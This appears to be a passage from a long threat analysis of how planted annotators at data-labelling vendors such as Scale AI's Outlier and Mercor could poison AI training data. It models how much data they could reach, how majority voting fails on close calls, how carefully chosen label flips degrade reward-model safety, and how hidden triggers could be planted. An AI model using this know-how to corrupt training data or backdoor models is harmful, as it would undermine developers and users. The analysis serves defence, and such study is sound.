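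Scale AI also advised supervisors to check submissions with a tool that tries to detect text written by ChatGPT. OpenAI's projects forbid reviewers to use such tools because the tools are unreliable. Even a perfect detector would have missed false information written by a person.

### Eight hundred spammers in one team

The former queue manager said that Scale AI's allocations team, which assigned contributors to projects, once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team. The newcomers then spammed "all of the tasks", and there weren't enough people to track them down.

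The figure of 800 is one unnamed person's recollection, and the coverage cites no document that confirms it. It is also unclear what the allocations team knew. The team may have carelessly sent 800 untested recruits who turned out to be spammers, or it may have transferred people whom another team had already caught, in which case Scale AI knowingly kept them working on a client's data. An internal file that later came to light was titled "move all cheating taskers", so staff did at least plan to move flagged workers, whether to another project or off the platform.

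Even if the true number was half as large, the allocations team put hundreds of bad workers on one client's tasks at once. By comparison, Katya's first project at Mercor had only hundreds of people in total.

Scale AI may have had better-qualified workers available. casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a researcher's polemical blog post, cites a year-long investigation by the journalism organisation Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly qualified people recruited as "AI tutors" sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal pay. The post accuses Scale AI of deliberately mismatching workers and tasks to keep wages down. That motive is hard to test from outside, and the investigation was not specifically about the Google project. But if the finding is right, better recruitment alone would not have solved the problem, because the company already had experts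 and gave the work to others.

### Scale AI's reply

Scale AI's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the article contained so many inaccuracies that "it's hard to keep track". He said the documents showed that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything went to customers, and that Scale AI had explained this to the magazine before publication.

There are good reasons to take the reply seriously. A company that was finding spam and trying to remove it would be expected to send memos about banning spammers and give advice on detecting machine-written text. Google also remained a customer for more than a year after April 2024, and reports that it was backing away appeared only after Meta agreed to buy 49 per cent of Scale AI. Google would probably have left sooner if the deliveries had been full of gibberish, since its staff could have spotted the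 problem by reading a few dozen items. Former workers may also have grievances, and ArnoldIT, although critical of Scale AI, advises caution about accounts from people who have left a company.

In the part of his statement quoted in the coverage, Osborne does not identify any of the inaccuracies or deny that spammers joined the programme. He describes what Scale AI delivered, while the former workers mostly describe what contractors submitted, so both accounts could be true. The payments to spammers don't show that Scale AI delivered their work, because a vendor can pay for an item and delete it afterwards.

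How well the safeguards worked matters more than whether they existed. Suppose each of the 800 spammers submitted ten items a week, which is slow for someone pasting in a chatbot's answers. If Scale AI caught 95 per cent of those 8,000 items, 400 would still reach Google every week. Osborne could then fairly say that there was a clear safeguard, even though Google could fairly complain of receiving a lot of spam.

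Three figures would largely settle the disagreement: how many items contractors submitted, how many Scale AI removed as spam, and how many bad items Google found in the batches it received. Google is best placed to check independently. If it kept the data, it could ask qualified people to reread a random sample. The coverage of the dispute includes none of these figures from Scale AI, its former workers or Google.

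The post on casilli.fr relays a TechCrunch report that another Scale AI client, Meta, found the company's data below the promised standard in 2025 and turned to Mercor and Surge AI. This is only weak evidence against Scale AI's safeguards, because the report is second-hand, it concerns later work, and data can be substandard without being spam.

### Documents open to anyone with the link

In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI had been managing work for major clients in public Google Docs. According to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025), the reporters found 85 documents containing thousands of pages of instructions, training data and other project material. Anyone with the link could open the documents and edit some of them. Some were marked "confidential".

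The files included spreadsheets of contractors' personal email addresses with labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One was titled "Good and Bad Folks". Others recorded pay disputes and listed people whom Scale AI had "mistakenly banned".

These lists partly support both sides' accounts. Scale AI was identifying cheats, as Osborne said, and there were enough of them that it used spreadsheets to keep track. The company also banned some people by mistake, so the label "cheating" doesn't prove that a particular worker cheated.

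The spreadsheets would have been more useful than an online discussion group to someone who wanted to bribe annotators. They showed which workers had ratings good enough to keep receiving tasks, and how to contact them. The records of pay disputes and mistaken bans identified people who might resent Scale AI. Workers marked as cheats would have been less useful, even if willing, because the company was already watching or had removed them.

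The editable files created a different risk. Someone could have misled honest annotators by changing a project's instructions, as a corrupt manager could, but without having to bribe a manager. There is no report that anyone tried. Annotators would probably have questioned a crude change, and such shared documents normally keep a history of edits. A small change to one rule for grading answers might have gone unnoticed for longer.

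### How a code name leads to a client

The open files revealed much of what code names are meant to hide. At least seven were instruction manuals for Google that described problems with Bard, such as its difficulty with complex questions, and how contractors should address them. Scale AI had tried to anonymize the files, but some still had Google's branding. The files for Meta included standards for how expressive a chatbot should sound and labelled audio clips for training it to speak. At least ten projects belonged to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Google and xAI declined to comment to Business Insider, and Meta did not respond.

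| Project or files | Client | What identified the client | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulba Experts | Google | Internal documents obtained by Inc. | Landymore |
| Seven instruction manuals | Google | References to Bard and, in some files, Google's branding | Ticong |
| Project Xylophone, with 700 conversation prompts | xAI | Openly accessible project files | Ticong |
| Project Lily | OpenAI | Leaked documents and real ChatGPT users' prompts | Cox |
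| Work on Outlier | Google and Meta | Documents that point to both, although Outlier names neither | AlgorithmWatch |

Besides revealing the client's name, such files could help a planted annotator write bad items that look like good ones, because the instructions describe the answers that reviewers want. The instructions may also show where the model is weakest. If Bard struggled with complex questions, Google presumably wanted human examples of how to answer them, and corrupt examples might do more harm on those questions than on subjects the model already handled well.

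Code names are often out of date by the time the press publishes them. The Bulba documents end in April 2024, and Inc. published its article in 2025, after Google had renamed Bard. Project Lily is an exception, since contractors were apparently still reading users' conversations when Cox reported on it in September 2026. People inside a project can learn the client's name much earlier, because anyone with the links could have read Scale AI's files while the work was under way. A single talkative contractor could have told an adversary which project to target.

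An outsider who knew that Bulba was the project for Google still could not choose to work on it, because the allocations team decided who did. The outsider could only apply to Scale AI and hope to be assigned to Bulba, or look for an annotator who was already on the project.

### What Scale AI has changed

After Business Insider's report, Scale AI said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly from the systems it manages. This should keep strangers out, but it can't prevent a contractor who needs the instructions from copying them, as the leak from Project Lily illustrates.

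In July 2025 Scale AI dismissed 200 employees, about 14 per cent of its workforce, and stopped working with 500 contractors. The contractors were probably contract staff rather than annotators, who number in the hundreds of thousands. According to OODA Loop's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment*, interim chief executive Jason Droege told staff that the data-labelling business had brought in too many people too quickly. He was explaining the job cuts, not admitting to poor vetting, but overly fast growth is consistent with what the former workers described. The cuts could also have worsened one of the problems they complained about, if the company lost some of the people who tracked down spammers.

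Two months later Droege said that Scale AI was moving beyond data labelling into AI applications and services, with a focus on government, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). The company still does annotation. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), summarising a Reuters report, says that Outlier had more than 900,000 freelancers in October 2026 and that they must now submit identity documents and a video of their face. These checks would have made it harder for a banned spammer to return under a new name, but an identity document does not prove that its owner has a doctorate, the qualification missing on the Google project.

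The same report lists Meta, OpenAI and Google as Outlier's clients. But Reuters had reported in June 2025 that Google was backing away from Scale AI, though Google had not confirmed it. According to Ticong, OpenAI had by then been reducing its work with Scale AI for months. Both companies may have kept or resumed some projects, or the list may be out of date. An adversary who joined Outlier to reach Google could not be sure of finding any of its work there.

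### Spammers and saboteurs in the same queue

Scale AI assigned the spammers to the Google project after they signed up; they had not planned to reach Google. An adversary who had told 20 people to join Remotasks in 2023 and claim advanced degrees might well have got some of them onto the project in the same way, at almost no cost. The odds would have been better than at many vendors because Google was a very large client. But assignments would still have depended on Scale AI, and a group of 20 would have been less likely than a group of hundreds to have anyone placed on the project. Some of the 20 might have spent the year working on another client's data.

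Sabotage would not necessarily have got through as easily as spam. Gibberish is easy to notice, and it led to the bans and the use of a detector. Saboteurs working from Kenya or Pakistan could have lost their accounts because of other people's spam, however carefully they wrote. If Google had rejected a batch because too much of it was nonsense, it would also have rejected any sabotage in that batch.

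A reviewer with hundreds of nonsensical items to remove has less time to check a fluent one. Scale AI also counted "writing incorrect information" as spam, which is what a saboteur would do. A reviewer who found a false answer about a drug dose would have had no reason to suspect anything but laziness. No evidence has emerged that anyone on the project corrupted data on purpose, but if someone did, Scale AI may have recorded them as a spammer.

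## How much of one client's data planted workers could reach

The 800 spammers reached Google's data because Scale AI's allocations team assigned them to it. For most annotators, too, a vendor's staff or software largely determines which client's tasks they see. An adversary could therefore get dozens of people past a vendor's identity checks and still corrupt very little of one developer's data.

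### How vendors assign tasks

Vendors publish few details about task routing, but their help guides for workers describe the main methods. In an open queue, anyone on the platform can take a task until none are left. Some Mindrift tasks work this way, but most of its projects admit only people who have qualified for them. Someone who has qualified for only one project gets no more project tasks once it closes, even if other projects are busy. Mindrift releases tasks in batches and announces new projects by email, so people who respond quickly get more of the work. It also warns that repeated rejections can reduce how much work a person is offered.

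Appen's platform, CrowdGen, filters workers by location, language, qualifications, equipment and sometimes age, according to its *Project allocation criteria*. It relies on what workers enter when they sign up, which they can change at any time, so a planted worker could enter whatever a project seems to need. The filter would stop them only if the vendor verified the answer or the work exposed the lie, as a project in Finnish probably would. For some specialist work, such as translation, law or healthcare, CrowdGen may invite people who did well on similar projects, and a planted worker would have to do a lot of honest work to be invited.

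Language filters can be very narrow. Mushro found that clients strongly prefer European Spanish to Latin American Spanish, and that recordings from Spain can pay more than three times as much. A project that accepts only speakers from Spain excludes most of the world's Spanish-speaking annotators, so anyone who can pass as Spanish joins a small pool of workers.

Some vendors assign people by hand. At Alignerr, an expert-data platform, project managers review workers' profiles and match them to upcoming projects, and everyone else stays on a waiting list. The match also depends on the worker's interview, according to Alignerr's *How do I start working on a project after onboarding?*, and workers see what a project involves and how much it pays before they accept it. Mercor's workers apply for each project separately. Some first do a work trial, and the project team can remove any worker, who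 has no right to appeal.

Outlier, by contrast, has moved toward giving workers more choice. Its *Your expertise, your choice* (2026) describes a "Marketplace", open to most contributors by January 2026, where people choose among projects that match their verified skills. The platform still matches some people automatically, and Outlier says workers can leave a project they don't like. A planted worker could use this freedom to move between projects in search of the target, but the code names would make it hard to know when they had found it.

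*Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) surveys more elaborate algorithms, which weigh workers' skills, reputation and current workload when assigning tasks. An algorithm that balanced workloads would stop a few fast workers from taking much more than their share. The vendors do not mention in their guides whether they use one.

### Idle weeks and sudden endings

An adversary who got someone onto the right project would still have little control over how long the work lasted. At Mercor, a background check typically takes one to two weeks, and a recruit can't start until it clears. A project as short as Katya's first one could begin and end while a planted worker was waiting. When Mercor pauses a project, it sets everyone's weekly limit to zero hours and gives no restart date. When a project ends, most contracts end the same day, and workers have to apply for other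 work.

Idle time is common elsewhere too. Mindrift says some projects run for months while others collect what they need in weeks, and that gaps of several days are normal even within an active project. Soul AI's *Why is My Task Queue Empty?* tells workers to expect a delay after joining a project and to attend "office hours", where managers announce when tasks will arrive.

Large projects can also end suddenly. On 11 November 2025, Mercor told the people tagging Instagram videos for Meta that their project, Musen, was ending because of "project scope changes" (Ngo, 2025, *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*). Several contractors had recently heard that it would run until the end of the year, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, which quotes Business Insider. One contractor quoted in Futurism's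 *Short Changed* said managers "kept stressing how happy the client was". Mercor called the information "inaccurate" but would not say which part. If the contractors are right, an adversary with people on Musen would have lost at least seven weeks of expected access to Meta's data.

A whole vendor can also shut down. Sama, which once annotated data for OpenAI and Meta, is winding down and liquidating its assets, according to a letter to creditors described in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). An adversary who had spent months building good ratings at such a vendor would have to start again elsewhere.

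Pauses and closures reduce the number of items that planted workers can submit and make it hard to plan an attack around a particular date or model. They don't reduce the planted workers' share of a project while it is running, because they affect honest workers just as much.

### Ten planted workers in a pool of 600

A simple formula gives the share. Suppose that the eligible pool for a project contains *E* people and that *k* of them are planted. In a given week each honest worker completes one unit of work and each planted worker completes *r* units. The honest workers together complete *E* − *k* units and the planted workers complete *rk*, so the planted workers' share of the total is:

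*rk* / (*E* − *k* + *rk*)

The inputs below are illustrative, because vendors don't publish the size of the pool for a named client's project. The larger pool is about the number of people who work on Mercor each week. The smaller one is a guess at the size of a specialist project, in line with the "hundreds" of people on Katya's first project. The last column assumes that three people label each item and the majority label is kept.

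| Planted workers (*k*) | Eligible pool (*E*) | Output of each, relative to normal (*r*) | Share of all items or labels | Share of items decided by a planted majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 | 1 | 0.03% | about one item in three million |
| 10 | 600 | 1 | 1.7% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 600 | 3 | 4.8% | 0.7% |

The size of the worker pool has the largest effect on the share of the client's data that planted workers could reach. Shrinking the pool from 30,000 people to 600 multiplies that share by 50, while tripling the planted workers' output multiplies it by slightly less than three.

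A planted worker could triple the normal output by working longer hours. If tasks are scarce and most people in the pool get about 13 hours of work a week, someone who is always at the computer and gets 40 hours will produce about three times as much. In the last row, planted workers are 1.7 per cent of the people but do 4.8 per cent of the work. A vendor that limits each worker's weekly hours, as Mercor does, can keep *r* closer to one.

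The formula counts everything that planted workers submit, including the honest work they do to keep their ratings up. If they submitted 4.8 per cent of the data and corrupted one item in ten, only about 0.5 per cent of the data would be corrupted, even before any review.

### Getting ten people onto the same project

The smaller pool applies only if all ten planted workers are already on the target's project, and getting them there may be the hardest part of the attack. Suppose a platform has 30,000 active workers, divided at random among 50 projects of 600 people each. With ten planted workers, the chance that at least one would land on a given project is 18 per cent. To get ten onto it, the adversary would need to plant about 500 workers.

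If the platform assigns tasks at random, planted workers can expect the same share of the target's project as they have of the whole platform. To get a larger share, the adversary needs some influence over which workers get the target's tasks.

A rare qualification would improve a planted worker's odds of landing on the target's project. Suppose that only 1,200 of the 30,000 workers qualify as chemists and that the platform has two chemistry projects of 600 people each. An adversary with 20 planted chemists could expect about ten of them to land on the target's project. With ordinary profiles, it would have to recruit 500 people to get the same result. Strict entry requirements keep out most impostors, but anyone who gets through competes with far fewer people for the work. A corrupt manager could remove the element of chance by assigning all ten to the project.

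An adversary willing to target any leading AI developer would need less luck. Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, found that Mercor relies heavily on revenue from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. A planted worker assigned at random at Mercor would therefore probably work on some leading developer's data. But ten planted workers spread over ten projects would each produce about 0.17 per cent of one project's data at the normal rate.

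### When three people label each item

Redundancy helps most when the right answer is clear. In the vegetarian dinner example, honest annotators would all choose the lentil soup. One planted worker who voted for the other soup would be outvoted two to one, so planted workers would need at least two of the three votes to get the wrong result.

If each of three votes has a probability *p* of coming from a planted worker, the probability that planted workers cast most of the votes is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Majority voting therefore cuts a planted share of 1.7 per cent about twentyfold, to 0.08 per cent, but cuts a share of 4.8 per cent only about sevenfold, to 0.7 per cent. Redundancy protects a project less as the planted group grows, and the client has to pay for three labels instead of one.

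The calculation assumes that the vendor assigns voters at random from the whole pool of 600 qualified workers. But only people who are working when the tasks arrive can vote on them, and that group can be much smaller. If a batch arrives late on a Sunday when only 60 workers are online, and all ten planted workers are among them, they make up a sixth of the available voters and would hold a majority on 7.4 per cent of the items in that batch.

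### Close calls

Honest annotators often disagree, especially about long answers to open-ended questions. Suppose both soups are vegetarian and half of honest annotators prefer each one. Without interference, each soup has a 50 per cent chance of winning a vote among three people. If one of the three is a planted worker who always votes for soup B, B loses only when both honest annotators choose A, so its chance of winning rises to 75 per cent.

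Across a whole project the effect is smaller, because most groups of three contain no planted worker. With a planted share of 1.7 per cent, soup B would win about 51.25 per cent of such votes instead of 50 per cent. If the client had asked only one person about each item, B would have won about 50.8 per cent. Collecting three labels makes planted workers slightly more powerful here, because a majority vote amplifies a small bias when honest workers are evenly split.

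This reversal also occurs when honest annotators are not evenly split. When the planted share is small, taking the majority of three labels increases the planted workers' influence if between about 21 and 79 per cent of honest annotators would choose the planted workers' preferred answer. Outside that range, where honest annotators agree more strongly, it reduces the planted workers' influence.

A planted worker who decides a close comparison usually does little harm, since many people would accept either answer. But if planted workers always favoured the same kind of answer in these comparisons, such as ones that flattered a particular government, they could teach the model a slight bias without ever choosing an answer that a reviewer would call wrong.

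### Demonstrations written by one person

Majority voting doesn't work for demonstrations, because three lawyers who draft the same contract will produce three different contracts. The client normally buys only one demonstration per task, so planted workers who write 4.8 per cent of the demonstrations contribute 4.8 per cent of the dataset, minus whatever reviewers reject.

Planted workers can produce many items even when their share of the data is small. Suppose again that a typical worker in the pool of 600 gets 13 hours a week and spends four hours on each demonstration. The project would produce roughly 2,000 demonstrations a week, and ten planted workers with 40 hours each would write 100 of them. If they corrupted every demonstration they wrote, they could submit 250 bad ones in two and a half weeks. If they corrupted only one in ten to protect their ratings, they would need 25 weeks,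 which is longer than many projects last.

Specialist datasets can be so small that one person could write a noticeable part of them. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026), by Mercor's chief executive and two colleagues, describes an experiment in which another company, Applied Compute, trained an open model with 355 billion parameters on 874 tasks written by Mercor's experts. The model's score on Mercor's own test of professional work nearly doubled. The tasks were spread across 50 simulated workplaces, with about 17 in each. If one expert had written all the tasks for a single workplace, they would have produced about 2 per cent of the dataset, a larger share than the ten planted workers with normal output would produce together in the pool of 600.

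Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that in a later experiment, with more tasks and a larger model, training on 1,928 expert tasks raised a 397-billion-parameter model's success rate from 16 to 27 per cent. The model made 16 attempts each time a task came up, so one misleading set of grading instructions could have produced 16 wrong scores each time.

Both experiments used honest data, so they make it plausible that a few dozen bad tasks could affect a model, but they didn't test this. Before the main training run, the team behind the later experiment checked whether the model could learn from a small sample of tasks, and found that some were hard to learn because the grading was faulty. The same check might have exposed crude sabotage. A client can also reread 874 tasks far more easily than 100,000 preference labels.

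### What poisoning experiments have found

Experiments on data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, give some idea of whether shares like 0.7 or 4.8 per cent would matter.

The most useful figures for preference labels come from *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026). *SAFER* studied reward models, which learn from preference labels how to score a chatbot's answers and are then used to train the chatbot. Its reward models were versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 labelled pairs of answers from two public safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix.

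The researchers reversed between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the labels. In some runs they picked the labels at random, and in others they searched the whole dataset for those that contributed most to safety. They then tested how well the reward models recognised the better answer in comparisons about safety and in ordinary conversation. The table gives the scores for the larger model, out of 100.

| Labels reversed | Safety, random choice | Safety, careful choice | Conversation, random choice | Conversation, careful choice |
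|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 94.9 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| 0.5% (about 510) | 94.7 | 86.9 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| 1% (about 1,020) | 94.5 | 84.2 | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| 2.5% (about 2,550) | 93.9 | 82.2 | 89.1 | 90.8 |
| 5% (about 5,100) | 93.9 | 75.1 | 84.6 | 90.5 |

Reversing even 5 per cent of the labels at random lowered the safety score by only one point and the conversation score by about four and a half. Reversing carefully chosen labels lowered the safety score much more, by eight points at 0.5 per cent and almost 20 at 5 per cent. The conversation score stayed slightly above its starting level, so a client that tested only ordinary conversation would have missed the problem.

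The effect also depended on how the researchers chose which 0.5 per cent to reverse. When they used a cruder method, the safety score fell by less than two points. All of these results come from small reward models, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with the damaged ones, so the effect on a leading developer's product could be larger or smaller.

The evidence on demonstrations is less consistent. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, added toxic examples to Dolly-15k, a public set of about 15,000 demonstrations. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the result and measured the toxicity of their replies to prompts in African American Vernacular English. With 200 toxic examples, or 1.3 per cent of the data, the smaller model's toxicity score rose from 0.6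 to 66.1. The larger model scored 5.3 with no toxic examples, 16.6 with 50 and 2.4 with 200.

The larger model's replies were less toxic after 200 bad examples than after none, which is unlikely to hold in general. The results suggest that 1.3 per cent can be enough to change a small model badly, but they are too erratic to give a threshold. Most reviewers would reject openly racist demonstrations, so getting that many through a vendor would be much harder.

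Abbas and colleagues summarise older experiments that reported strong effects from about 100 bad examples (2023) and from 1 per cent of the data (2024). These results are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since changed their models and training methods.

### What an annotator can't choose

The planted workers' 4.8 per cent may be less dangerous than it looks next to the 0.5 per cent that did so much damage in the reward model experiment. The researchers could search all 102,000 pairs for the most important labels, whereas an annotator can change only the items that arrive in their queue.

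If the vendor assigned items at random, planted workers with a 4.8 per cent share would receive about 25 of the 510 labels that the researchers chose, and those with a 1.7 per cent share would receive eight or nine. If three people labelled each item and the honest ones agreed, planted workers with the 4.8 per cent share would decide the result for only three or four of the 510.

Planted workers would still be more dangerous than random error. They can read each item before deciding whether to answer honestly, so they could mislabel only the questions about safety. Labels outside the top 510 also seem to matter, since reversing more of them in the experiment did more harm. The effect of a planted group would therefore probably fall between the results for random and careful choice. No experiment covered here tested a group that could choose freely which items to mislabel, but only within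 4.8 per cent of the data.

Theoretical work tends to give the attacker even more freedom. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) describes a malicious annotator who can change only labels as "arguably the most realistic scenario". But it assumes that this annotator has access to the whole labelled dataset and can change any label in it, which no worker on the platforms described above could do. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) also lets the attacker choose among all the comparisons. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025), the attacker adds new comparisons instead of changing old ones, but knows everything about the existing data and the training method.

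These assumptions are reasonable for a worst-case analysis, because a developer may want to know what the best-informed attacker could achieve. But they fit a thief who has broken into the client's servers, or a corrupt insider at the client, much better than someone in Katya's position.

The mismatch is smaller for demonstrations. On some projects, including Katya's first one, annotators write the prompts as well as the answers, so they can choose the subject of each bad item, much as Abbas and colleagues did. The main limits on them are the project's instructions, the reviewers and the number of tasks they get.

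### Data from several vendors

The shares so far are for one vendor's project. If the client mixes that vendor's data with other vendors' data, the planted workers' share of the mixture is their share of the project multiplied by that vendor's portion of the mixture. The table uses the pool of 600 with ten planted workers.

| Output and method | Vendor supplies all the data | Vendor supplies a fifth | Vendor supplies a fifteenth |
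|---|---|---|---|
| Normal output, one person per item | 1.7% | 0.33% | 0.11% |
| Triple output, one person per item | 4.8% | 0.97% | 0.32% |
| Normal output, majority of three | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| Triple output, majority of three | 0.7% | 0.14% | 0.05% |

The last column is for a client that buys equal amounts from 15 vendors, the number Silva counted for Google and for Microsoft. Few clients are likely to divide any one kind of work so evenly. A fifth is probably more realistic for a large order of preference labels, though this too is a guess.

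When the client's own staff also produce data, the vendors' share falls further. If employees produced half of a dataset, every figure in the table would fall by half. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes engineers whom Meta drafted to label data in a unit of 6,500 people. Many of the engineers resented the work, which may have lowered the quality of their labels.

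The planted workers' data is diluted only if the client mixes it with other data. All 874 tasks in Mercor's first experiment came from one vendor. A developer that wanted to improve its model's legal skills might also buy a small dataset from a single supplier and use it in a separate training stage. In that case, the first column applies.

It is also unclear whether an attack's success depends on the share of bad data or the number of bad items. According to Yang and colleagues, the analysis by Nika and colleagues implies that the number of comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the honest dataset. The experiment with 250 malicious documents suggests instead that the number of bad items matters, since a small fixed number was enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a large model.

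The two results may differ because the attackers want different things. An attacker who wants to change how a model answers ordinary questions has to outweigh the honest examples of good answers. An attacker who wants to plant a hidden behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase has little to outweigh, because few honest examples include that phrase. Buying from more vendors should therefore protect a client quite well against a general decline in its model, but much less well against a hidden behaviour.

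An adversary could also undo the dilution by infiltrating every vendor. If five vendors each supplied a fifth of the data and each ran a project with 600 people, the adversary would need ten planted workers on each project, or 50 in all, to restore the original 1.7 per cent. If each vendor's platform had 30,000 people and assigned them to projects at random, the adversary would have to plant about 2,500 workers across the platforms to get 50 onto the projects. Only something like the North Korean scheme could supply that many. If the projects required a qualification as rare as chemistry in the earlier example, about 100 planted workers would be enough.

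## Identity checks at Outlier and controls on task allocation

An adversary who needs to plant 500 workers to get ten onto one project must get all 500 past a vendor's identity check. Outlier, Scale AI's platform, has had a check that is harder to pass since 2024.

### What Outlier collects

In February 2024 Outlier restricted each worker on its generative AI projects to one country. Its *Working Location Policy* (2024) lets the company demand a government identity document and pause the account of anyone who works from another country. Workers who move must supply a document issued by the new country, which a foreign student might not have.

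Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), as revised in July 2024, allowed the company to ask for proof of identity "in certain instances" and did not mention measuring faces. By September 2025, Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers Outlier, allowed much more extensive checks. Scale AI may collect selfies, recordings and images of identity documents when someone signs up "and at regular intervals thereafter". Scale AI and its contractors, such as the identity-verification company Persona, can use them to measure the person's face or check their skills. Scale AI keeps these data for up to two years after the person last uses the service, or as the law requires. It may also give clients a worker's name, location and qualifications.

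Outlier also monitors some workers' screens. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a company notice dated 19 August 2026. On projects that require monitoring, software captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. It can capture other browser tabs and private notifications, but it can't use the webcam or microphone.

A project with 600 people each working 13 hours a week would produce 468,000 images a week, far too many for staff to review. Outlier uses automated detection, and deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. If a client noticed something odd in a batch three weeks after the work was done, most of the images would already have been deleted.

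Outlier's *Community Guidelines* forbid workers to share, buy or sell accounts, open more than one, or hide their location. They also bar anyone in North Korea, Iran, Cuba, Syria, Sudan or Ukraine. These rules give the company grounds to close an account once it finds a problem, but someone who rents an account is already breaking them.

### The noyb complaints

On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Each complaint concerns one worker, according to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026). The group filed them where the workers live because Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead.

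The complaints make three accusations:

- Advertising and analytics trackers follow people while they work. Reuters, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, reported up to 19 trackers and said that they recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris group, found that they could rebuild a whole work session as a video from the resulting file.
- Workers must repeatedly send identity documents and video of their faces to Persona, without being told why.
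- Scale AI did not answer workers who asked for copies of their own data.

In its announcement *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb calls the biometric checks "invasive" and the surveillance a clear violation of the workers' rights. It wants the regulators to fine Scale AI and examine how Outlier assigns tasks.

Scale AI rejected the accusations the next day, telling The Register that they were unfounded and inaccurate, and that it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent. According to Reuters, the company said that verification and monitoring prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and ensure correct pay. It also said that workers turn on the screen recording themselves, and that it neither sells their personal data nor trains clients' models on it. Popular AI reported that regulators had not established any wrongdoing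 as of 3 November.

Scale AI could remove the advertising trackers without helping planted annotators, since TikTok and LinkedIn trackers don't stop account renting. Removing them might even help its clients. noyb's lawyer asked why Facebook should know which tasks people are working on, and Google might ask the same, because Facebook's owner, Meta, competes with Google.

The face checks are a harder case, because they do deter account renting. Under the GDPR, face measurements used to identify someone are specially protected, and a company's "legitimate interest" is not enough to justify collecting them. The company normally needs explicit consent, which the person must be free to refuse. Yet Scale AI's 2025 policy gives legitimate interest as its legal basis for verifying identity. The company may obtain separate consent at the time of the check, as its reply suggests, but a worker who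 would lose their income by refusing may not be free to refuse. Its best defence may be that the same policy offers some workers another way to verify their identity "under certain circumstances", though it is unclear how often Scale AI makes that offer.

If the regulators side with noyb, Scale AI might have to offer every European worker an alternative, such as a video call with a member of staff. Ten-minute calls with 100,000 workers would take almost 17,000 hours. If Scale AI instead dropped the repeated checks in Europe, European accounts, already among the most sought-after, would become safer to rent.

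### Honest workers who lose their accounts

Scale AI's files listed people it had "mistakenly banned". The worker in India who told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had suspended him without pay may also have been suspended by mistake, though only his side is public. No one has published what proportion of bans are mistakes.

The screen monitoring could add to them. According to Popular AI, the August notice allows Outlier to suspend an account or withhold payment after an automated detection, and in severe cases a single image is enough. A worker who had a chatbot open for a private reason might struggle to explain it, particularly since the guidelines forbid workers to keep their own records of their tasks. Scale AI would hold nearly all the evidence, so the complaint about unanswered data requests is more serious than it first looks.

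Workers whose Outlier accounts are deactivated can appeal. According to an undated form, they should email support, allow four days for a review and then supply their ticket number. Scale AI said in *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* (2025) that it had quadrupled its support team and added a chatbot for common problems. But even a successful appeal could come too late on a short project like Katya's first at Mercor, which lasted only days.

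Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) treats shared accounts more gently. It sends a warning first and may close the account if the sharing continues. When one person has several accounts, MTurk keeps the one that appears most active and offers to correct mistakes. This leniency helps families who didn't know the rules, but it also alerts a planted annotator that Amazon has noticed something.

### "Identity in depth"

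The FBI's October 2026 notice on North Korean workers advises companies to use "identity in depth", a term adapted from computer security, where defenders set up several layers of protection because any one may fail. Under this approach, companies check identity throughout a person's employment, limit what each worker can access, and combine many weak signs instead of relying on one decisive test. The notice recommends asking for several documents or a live check, and having managers and the security, personnel and IT departments compare what they know. It warns against relying on lists of banned names, which can shut out qualified applicants and harm the people whose identities were stolen.

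A rough calculation shows why one warning sign is not enough. Suppose that 1 per cent of Outlier's 900,000 accounts are rented, and that each of three signs appears in half of the rented accounts and 5 per cent of the honest ones, independently of the others. The signs are a new device, a new payment account, and work at hours when people in the owner's country are usually asleep.

| Signs required before the platform acts | Rented accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged |
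|---|---|---|
| One particular sign | 4,500 | 44,550 |
| Two particular signs | 2,250 | about 2,230 |
| All three | 1,125 | about 110 |

If the platform closed every account with a new device, about ten in eleven of the people it banned would be honest. If it closed only accounts with all three signs, it would ban few honest people but miss seven in eight of the rented accounts. It could avoid this choice by following the FBI's advice and using weak signs only to decide whom to examine more closely. But examining 49,000 accounts with a new device would take a large team.

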